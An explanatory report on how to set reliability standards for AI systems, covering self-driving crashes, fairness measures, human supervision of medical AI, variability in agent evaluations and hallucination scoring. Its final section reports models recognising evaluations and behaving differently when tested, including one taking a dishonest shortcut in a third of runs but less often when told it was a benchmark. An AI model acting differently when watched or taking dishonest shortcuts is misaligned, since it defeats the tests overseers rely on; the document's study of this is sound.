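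Uber's converted Volvo had a factory emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident with its system active and ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so both systems could run together. It also kept an object's tracking record when its classification changed, and phased out the one-second suppression.

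A performance standard has to limit both needless braking and missed hazards. A limit on needless braking alone would have favoured Uber's suppression rule, while a standard that limited only missed hazards would favour a car that brakes for shadows.

### A pull-over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, uses reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

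This second movement was meant as a safety measure. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a collision because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another one. Engineers call the intended end state a "minimal risk condition". The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect the person under the car, although a side camera showed her legs. The car stopped only because the software detected a slipping wheel; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

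The technical investigators identified no hardware or software failure. A mapping error helped trigger the movement, but Koopman argues that any such function has to cope with mapping errors because they are inevitable. He suggests that complaints about stalled Cruise cars blocking the streets may have influenced the decision to move so quickly. He also warns that the term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, since the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A 2018 Arizona order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to declare that the cars could reach such a condition. A company could truthfully declare this about a car with Cruise's pull-over function.

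A law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, describes the accident as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. Those miles had not revealed the problem because the function involved acts only after a collision, and it had never faced an injured pedestrian on the road before. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars, telling NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that a car might try to pull over when it should stay where it was.

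### When many cars stop at once

Having a confused car stop and wait for help can cause problems when many cars stop at once, even though it may seem safer. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) cites a Reuters report on a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A number of Waymo robotaxis met dead traffic signals and stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo halted its service for the day. The sudden, widespread stoppages appear to have overwhelmed its remote staff.

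Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs three minutes of remote help every ten hours. On average, five cars need help at any moment, so ten staff can usually cope. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask for help at once, the same ten people need an hour and a half to help them all. Meanwhile, the fleet can block roads that fire engines and ambulances need, even if each car behaves sensibly by itself.

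Tests of one car at a time can't reveal this problem, so a maker has to test the fleet and its support staff together, during events that affect many cars at once, such as a power cut or the loss of a mobile network. A standard also shouldn't prescribe one default for every emergency. In the two San Francisco cases, the pull-over that injured the pedestrian would have complied with a rule to clear the road, and the stalled cars with a rule to stay put.

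### Fairness measures that conflict

Sometimes the requirements themselves conflict, and no design can meet them all. This happens when a regulator wants a detector to treat two groups equally. Several measures of equal treatment look reasonable:

- The predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct.
- The miss rate (FNR, for false negative rate) is the share of people with the condition who get no alarm.
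- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the condition who get an alarm.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, who was studying tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, set out an identity that links these measures to the prevalence of the condition in the group, here called the base rate p:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This rearranges the earlier formula for the share of correct alarms. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

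In a hypothetical example, a detector screens two groups of 1,000 people for an illness, with base rates of 30 and 50 per cent. It has a predictive value of 70 per cent and a miss rate of 30 per cent in both. In the first group, 300 people are ill and the detector finds 210 of them. Those are 70 per cent of its alarms, so it raises 300 alarms, of which 90 are false. Since 700 people are healthy, the false positive rate is about 13 per cent. In the second group, the detector finds 350 of the 500 ill people and raises 150 false alarms among the 500 healthy ones, a rate of 30 per cent. A healthy person in the second group is therefore more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the first.

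A regulator could require equal false positive rates, but then one of the other measures has to differ between the groups. The table holds the figures for the group with the lower base rate fixed and shows how those for the other group change.

| Measures kept equal | Measure that differs | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value, miss rate | False positive rate | 13% | 30% |
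| False positive rate, miss rate | Predictive value | 70% | 84% |
| Predictive value, false positive rate | Miss rate | 30% | 70% |

If both groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, everything on the right of the identity is equal except p/(1 − p). The false positive rates can then match only if the base rates match or the detector raises no false alarms. A detector that never raises any alarm also avoids the conflict, but it is useless. A standard that demanded equality on all three measures would therefore exclude almost every real product used on groups with different base rates, however carefully the product was designed.

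The usual reply is that a regulator can choose the measure that matters most for the use instead of requiring all three. In a programme that offers extra nursing, a missed patient loses help while a false alarm wastes some of a nurse's time, so the miss rate matters more. For a tool that helps to decide who stays in jail, there is a strong case for prioritising the false positive rate. Because not every measure can be satisfied at once, Obermeyer and colleagues chose to test whether patients with the same score were equally ill, which suits a programme that ranks patients by need.

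This reply is sound, but it means that setting the technical requirement involves judging whose errors count most, and the people on either side of a decision may disagree about that. A regulator should make this choice openly and in advance, or makers will report whichever measure favours their product.

A regulator can also set limits instead of demanding equality. The detector in the example would pass a rule that, in every group, at most 30 per cent of ill people are missed and at most 30 per cent of healthy people get a false alarm. The identity does not rule out tightening both limits as detectors improve. With a predictive value of 95 per cent and a miss rate of 5 per cent, the false positive rates for the two groups would be about 2 and 5 per cent. The ratio between the rates would stay the same, but far fewer people would suffer from the difference.

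If the label is wrong, the regulator may equalise the wrong thing, as anyone would have done who checked the care-management algorithm against cost.

### Checking targets and safeguards

A standard can require makers to state what their model predicts, what the product is for, and why predicting the first is a fair way to achieve the second. They should then test the model against at least one independent measure of the real aim, separately for each relevant group. This would have been feasible for the care-management algorithm because the hospital already held the diagnoses and laboratory results. Makers could also train the same model on several plausible targets and report whom each version would select. The choice between targets may involve a conflict of interest. The model that predicted illness found more of the sickest patients, but the patients it selected accounted for a smaller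 share of total costs. An organisation that mainly wants to save money might therefore still prefer the model that predicted costs, and it would have to disclose that aim when stating the product's purpose.

Makers can apply the same hazard analysis to safeguards that they apply to other functions, as Becker and colleagues did with antilock control. For a pull-over function, the hazard is that the car moves with someone underneath. Koopman proposes requiring that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, be clear before the car moves again. Testers could check the requirement with a dummy under a stationary car.

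Hazard analysis can miss events that nobody imagines. Cruise staff called the chain of events in their accident, in which another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, an "insane hypothetical". Analysts could have found the hazard without foreseeing that chain by asking what the pull-over would do if a person were under the car for any reason. The same analysis should cover the removal of safeguards. The NTSB criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking without replacing its full capabilities. A standard could require a maker that switches off a safeguard to show that the replacement performs at least as well.

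Some side effects will appear only after release. Makers can record every time a safeguard acts or holds back an action, even when nobody is hurt. Suppressed braking and pull-overs are much more common than serious crashes, so these records could reveal a pattern of bad decisions before someone dies. For tools that predict who needs help, makers can check whether the people passed over turned out to need it. Outsiders can rarely check this because most such algorithms are proprietary. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so only because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with data on the patients' later health. A standard could require makers to give independent assessors the same access.

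## Human supervision as a safeguard

When a maker cannot show that a model is reliable enough by itself, a regulator can still allow its use on the condition that a person supervises it. This is normal in medicine, where the tool suggests a diagnosis, the doctor remains responsible for it, and everyone assumes the doctor will notice when the tool is wrong.

Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can effectively oversee them. This supervision is meant particularly for risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match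 before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain that the Act requires makers to enable supervisors to be aware of this bias. But a supervisor who knows about the bias can still give in to it, and Article 14 doesn't set how many errors a supervisor has to catch.

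### The catch rate

Suppose a model errs in a share e of cases and the supervisor catches a share c of those errors. The share of cases that still end in an error is

e(1 − c)

If the model errs in 1 per cent of cases and the supervisor catches 90 per cent of the errors, uncaught errors remain in 0.1 per cent of cases. If the supervisor catches only 30 per cent, they remain in 0.7 per cent. The model and the supervision rule are the same in both examples, so a standard that relies on supervision needs to include a test of the supervisor's catch rate.

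Supervisors also overrule correct outputs. If they do so in a share w of the cases that the model got right, and each such override produces an error, the total becomes

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If a model gets 1 per cent of outputs wrong, and its supervisor catches 90 per cent of those errors but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of correct outputs, the total error rate is 1.09 per cent, slightly higher than with no supervisor. Correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to one, so overruling even 1 per cent of them adds more errors than the supervisor removes. If the supervisor catches only 30 per cent of errors, supervision reduces the total only when fewer than about 0.3 per cent of correct outputs are overruled. A regulator may still accept many wrong overrides if they do little harm compared with the errors that supervision prevents.

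### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

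The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second group. These averages include the three cases without inserted errors. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the good advice that only the first group had. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

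Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment that comes closer to measuring a catch rate. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the results to a model that errs in 1 per cent of cases.

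| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Errors left if the model errs in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.80% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.75% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.55% |

Catch rates in real clinics could be higher or lower. The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, which may have made them careless. But the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a real product, and people may be less watchful when errors are rare.

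A tool can also mislead its users by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. A regulator who assumed that readers using the AI would catch its misses at their unaided rate would have greatly overestimated how many they caught.

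People and models also tend to fail on the same cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations on difficult cases between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant and 62.3 per cent without one. The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors couldn't see it, so the researchers could check how often both made the same mistake. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 38.8 per cent for doctors who didn't see it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. Still,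 the 38.8 per cent figure suggests that a supervisor would miss many of the model's errors even without automation bias.

A supervisor who notices an AI's error may still follow it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images while seeing wrong AI estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

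### When supervisors overrule a correct system

Human supervisors can cause more errors by overriding a system than they correct. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examines how doctors used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. With the AI's help, the doctors reached the right answer in about 74 per cent of cases. In another 16 per cent, they rejected the AI's correct answer and were wrong. These figures imply that the AI was right in about 85 per cent of cases. The doctors corrected a little over a third of its errors but rejected nearly a fifth of its correct answers, so they would have done better by always following it.

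The gap can be wider in written cases. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

In breast screening, supervision trades off missed cancers against false alarms. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has two people read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements, which is called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with Google's AI in the past records of 45,602 women and had 22 readers arbitrate. They counted cancers found up to 39 months later, so even good readers had low sensitivity.

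Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 65.4 per cent of the cancers, and both had cleared 88.2 per cent of the women without cancer. Arbitration lowered the first figure to 49.2 per cent and raised the second to 96.8 per cent. It prevented roughly 3,900 needless recalls but also cleared almost 120 women who had cancer or developed it later. The AI had correctly flagged 93 of these women, but it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers could check the location, so the arbitrators often had good reason to distrust it. The process was no worse than using two human readers and would have taken an estimated 40 per cent less reading time.

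### Whether supervisors lose their skill

A supervisor who relies on a tool for months may become worse at the task, in which case a catch rate measured before approval would no longer apply. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. In the 1,443 examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the tool was introduced to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

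The fall in detection remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, but Poland had also suspended its screening programme, and the centres were performing almost twice as many examinations as before. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. This suggests that different patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

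A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period and 27.2 per cent after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline, though that study covered a single centre and developers of the tool took part. The evidence for a loss of skill is therefore weak, but a regulator can check for one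 cheaply by periodically measuring supervisors' unaided performance.

### Several machines and little time

A doctor usually judges one case at a time, while a remote operator may watch many robots or vehicles. The National Academies committee reports that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and the number of robots grows.

An operator supervising many machines can miss a hazard because they are looking at another screen. Suppose the operator checks each machine's screen in turn for five seconds, and a hazard is visible for ten seconds before it causes harm. With two machines, the operator sees every hazard in time. With twenty, a full round takes 100 seconds, so the operator sees only about one in ten hazards in time, even if they recognise every hazard they look at. Alarms can direct the operator's attention, but only to hazards that the software has detected.

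A person may have too little time to intervene even when supervising a single machine. Someone who has been watching passively has to look up, understand the situation and act, so when a warning comes as late as it did in the Uber accident, supervisors will catch almost no errors in time.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise flawed tools that an agency could not otherwise defend. They also let vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to the supervisor. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green later pointed out that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

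Doctors are already in this kind of position. Sánchez notes that they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong advice, and for ignoring available information if they reject correct advice.

Defenders of human supervision can cite the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, as evidence that the practice works in some settings. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual two readers. AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, with the same false-positive rate and a 44 per cent lower workload. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, so these readers did not seem to miss more of the dangerous tumours.

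MASAI did not test the AI without people, so it can't show that people and AI together do better than either alone. For that comparison, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for the same version of Google's AI that Warren and colleagues used, also with 39 months of follow-up.

| Who decides | Cancers flagged | False alarms among women without cancer |
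|---|---|---|
| First human reader alone | 43.7% | 4.8% |
| AI alone | 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Human reader and AI, with arbitration | 49.2% | 3.2% |

The team raised fewer false alarms than either the single reader or the AI alone. It found more cancers than the single reader but fewer than the AI. The comparison is rough because the last row comes from a different group of women.

Better design can also improve supervision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than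 the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the three models recognising ChatGPT's errors, so it would fail on a mistake that all the models share.

Supervision works better for images than for diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this is because image outputs are easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, supervision is weakest where the supervisor can't easily verify an output.

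The reply doesn't refute Green, because the successful programmes measured what the team could do, whereas most of the policies he criticises assume it. Green doesn't want to abolish supervision. He proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned supervision works, then submit both to public review. The practical disagreement is about what to do without such evidence, and Green's position is more convincing here because a regulator who doesn't know what share of errors the supervisor catches has no basis for treating the supervisor as a safeguard.

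### Testing the supervisor

A standard can require makers to test the system together with the people who will use it, at their normal workload. Makers should report separately how often people catch the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it, and should compare the team's performance with that of the people alone and the system alone. The test should include cases where the system gives a wrong answer and cases where it fails to raise an alarm.

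Such tests can require many cases. If a model errs in 1 per cent of cases, testers need about 10,000 to observe 100 errors. If supervisors catch 90 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 82 and 95 per cent. Testers can save time by inserting errors, but if half the cases are wrong, as in the trials with ChatGPT, participants may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

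The test conditions can then become limits on use. If operators achieved the required catch rate while watching four machines, the maker can't assign them eight. For systems that need a quick reaction, the maker should measure how long an unprepared person takes to notice a problem and act, and show that the system gives at least that much warning. If the maker can't show this, it should assume in the safety case that the supervisor catches nothing.

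Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override a system, but says the idea still needs validation. The override rate alone can mislead. If a model errs in 1 per cent of cases, a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the errors and never overrules a correct output overrides 0.9 per cent of outputs. A supervisor who catches 30 per cent of the errors and overrules 0.6 per cent of correct outputs has almost the same override rate, but leaves about 13 times as many errors, counting the correct outputs wrongly overruled. Users therefore need to record each override with its reason, and someone has to check later whether the user or the system was right. The same check should cover a random sample of accepted outputs, because these include the errors that supervisors missed.

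An update to the model can change the share of errors that supervisors catch, even if the supervisors stay the same. A new version may make fewer errors, but they may be more plausible and so harder to catch. The maker therefore has to retest the model and its supervisors together, as well as the model alone.

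## Generative models and agents: variable answers and unstable tests

Testers can compare a pedestrian detector's output with one correct answer, but there is rarely a single correct answer for generative models, which produce open-ended content such as text. A large language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and a great many of them may be acceptable. An agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can also search files, run programs or place orders. Its output is a long series of actions, and two very different series may both complete the same task.

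Testers use automatic checks where they can, such as running a program the model has written. Otherwise they rely on human graders or on a second language model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes limit what the test can show. If a judge is wrong about 1 per cent of answers, its verdicts alone can't establish a failure rate of one in 10,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the judge, the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty among the choices that change how agents rank.

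Results also depend on wording. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running each task with the original instructions and again with a paraphrase, then dividing the success rate with paraphrases by the success rate with the originals. A customer-service agent, for example, should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. Its operating domain includes every way a customer might phrase a request, and its maker can sample those phrasings but can't list them all.

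Many makers also build their products on a model that another company runs on its own servers. If the supplier replaces the model, the product needs retesting even though its maker has changed nothing. A maker can ask for a fixed version, but can use it only as long as the supplier keeps it running.

### Why identical runs differ

To choose the next token, a language model calculates a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

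pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This is called sampling. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at a temperature (T) of 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become 69 and 31 per cent. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100 per cent, so a temperature of zero should give the same answer every time.

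In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models, each in two different agent programs, on 500 software-repair tasks. They repeated every configuration ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs of the same configuration. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero. One agent's score ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent.

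The remaining variation comes partly from rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the computer rounds 10²⁰ + 1 to 10²⁰. The order of additions therefore affects the result. Suppliers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip orders its additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is. Different hardware can have the same effect. The discrepancies are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. One changed token may lead an agent to open a different file, and everything it does afterwards builds on that change. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

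Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the random numbers, the hardware and the order of additions, though this slows the model down. Investigators could then replay an accident exactly. But a model that gives a wrong answer will repeat it every time it gets the same question, and a customer who rephrases the question may still get a different answer. Setting the temperature to zero can also make a model solve fewer tasks. In one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 per cent at zero.

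The earlier formula for the probability of failure counted each input x as either right or wrong. For a model whose answers vary, the count becomes q(x), the share of runs in which the model gets x wrong:

P(failure) = Σ q(x) · Pr(x)

Testing every input once gives an estimate of this total, but it can't show whether a few inputs always fail or many fail occasionally.

### What repeated runs reveal

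*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as reproducible success and measures it by the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of several runs. Researchers compare this with the share it completes at least once. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports both shares for an agent that is based on Anthropic's Sonnet model and attempted 87 tasks five times each. The table adds two agents from the software-repair study. The two studies used different tasks, so the table shows how much each agent's results vary, but not which agent is best.

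| Agent | Average success in one run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Sonnet | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4 per cent chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all five runs on only 0.5 per cent of tasks, and in at least one run on 88 per cent. The real figures are much closer together because it solves some tasks nearly always and others never. On the remaining tasks, the result varies by chance, and a single run counts some of them as successes. The Sonnet agent completed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time.

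A steady average score can hide varying results on individual tests. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same coding agent five times and got almost the same overall score each time (a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100). Yet of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

High consistency doesn't show that an agent works, since an agent can fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, includes a group of tasks on which 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts. Retrying hardly helped because the same failures recurred.

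A standard could require repeated runs, but it would have to specify how many. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which cites the software-repair study, detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs of the whole test, and detecting one point takes about 36. Those numbers are for comparing averages, and showing that failures are rare takes far more runs, by the 3/p rule.

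### Why training rewards confident guesses

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence. Researchers call these hallucinations, a word Shaw rejects because it makes plain errors look like a person's quirks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to two causes.

The first arises when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so anyone can turn it into a classifier that accepts a sentence as valid if its probability is above some threshold. A model that almost never generated errors would therefore also be good at telling valid sentences from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that runs the other way. Leaving out some correction terms, it is

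error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying

Some facts follow no pattern that would help a classifier. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained to match that text and answering from memory should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. A system that looks facts up or declines to answer can avoid these errors, and Kalai and colleagues don't regard hallucination as inevitable.

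The second reason models don't decline to answer more often is the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess.

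Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model that is 60 per cent sure does better to abstain. The arithmetic shows that present scoring rewards guessing, though not how much of the hallucination in current products it causes. A regulator can use the method either way, by setting t according to the harm a wrong answer would do. The test would also need a minimum share of questions answered, or a model that never answers would pass.

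### How errors accumulate

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees the result. If each step is correct with probability s, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, then the probability of completing a task of n steps is sⁿ. With s = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 37 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of such tasks, the agent would have to get 99.99 per cent of its steps right.

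Real agents often detect that a program has crashed and fix it. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only 0.1 per cent of steps leave a lasting error and it completes 90 per cent of the tasks. Errors may also cluster in a few tasks. If an agent misreads the instructions in 1 per cent of tasks, gets every step of those tasks wrong and makes no mistakes in the others, it still gets 99 per cent of its steps right, but it completes 99 per cent of its tasks rather than 37 per cent.

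OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates by how long a person would need to do the task. The figures allow a rough check of whether lasting errors occur independently and at a constant rate. If they did, a task twice as long would have the square of the shorter task's success rate.

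| Month | Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | Predicted for 4–8 hours | Actual for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 21% | 35% |

Success fell more slowly with task length than the formula predicts. Clustering or recovery from mistakes could explain this, but the researchers also chose which tasks to delegate and may have handed over only the long ones that suited an agent. OpenAI cautions that such choices may have changed between March and October. The type of work affected success more than length did. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

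Success can also fall faster with task length than the formula predicts. Carchidi describes tests of o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on puzzles that ask for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks. It solved 97.8 per cent of the standard puzzles but only 23.6 per cent of those that needed at least 20 moves. Even if the standard puzzles had needed only one move each, independent errors would give success rates of 64 per cent at 20 moves and 41 per cent at 40. Newer models are far more capable, but the result shows why a certifier can't calculate success on long tasks from tests on short ones, and has to use tests as long as the tasks themselves.

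### When the model recognises a test

A test of behaviour is informative only if the system behaves the same way in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may appear in its written reasoning or only in its internal calculations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discusses the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

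In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests would make them almost worthless. Suppose a model misbehaved in one run in 100 in real use but never when it recognised a test, and it recognised 96 per cent of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only one run in 2,500.

A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently as a result, however, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when the instructions began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

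OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its scores substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was false. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

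A certifier therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed margin, because the direction of the error varies. Measuring how often a model recognises tests isn't enough either. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal states linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. Makers can measure the effect by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model that they are tests, and by comparing test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

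### Whether such models are fit for safety-critical use

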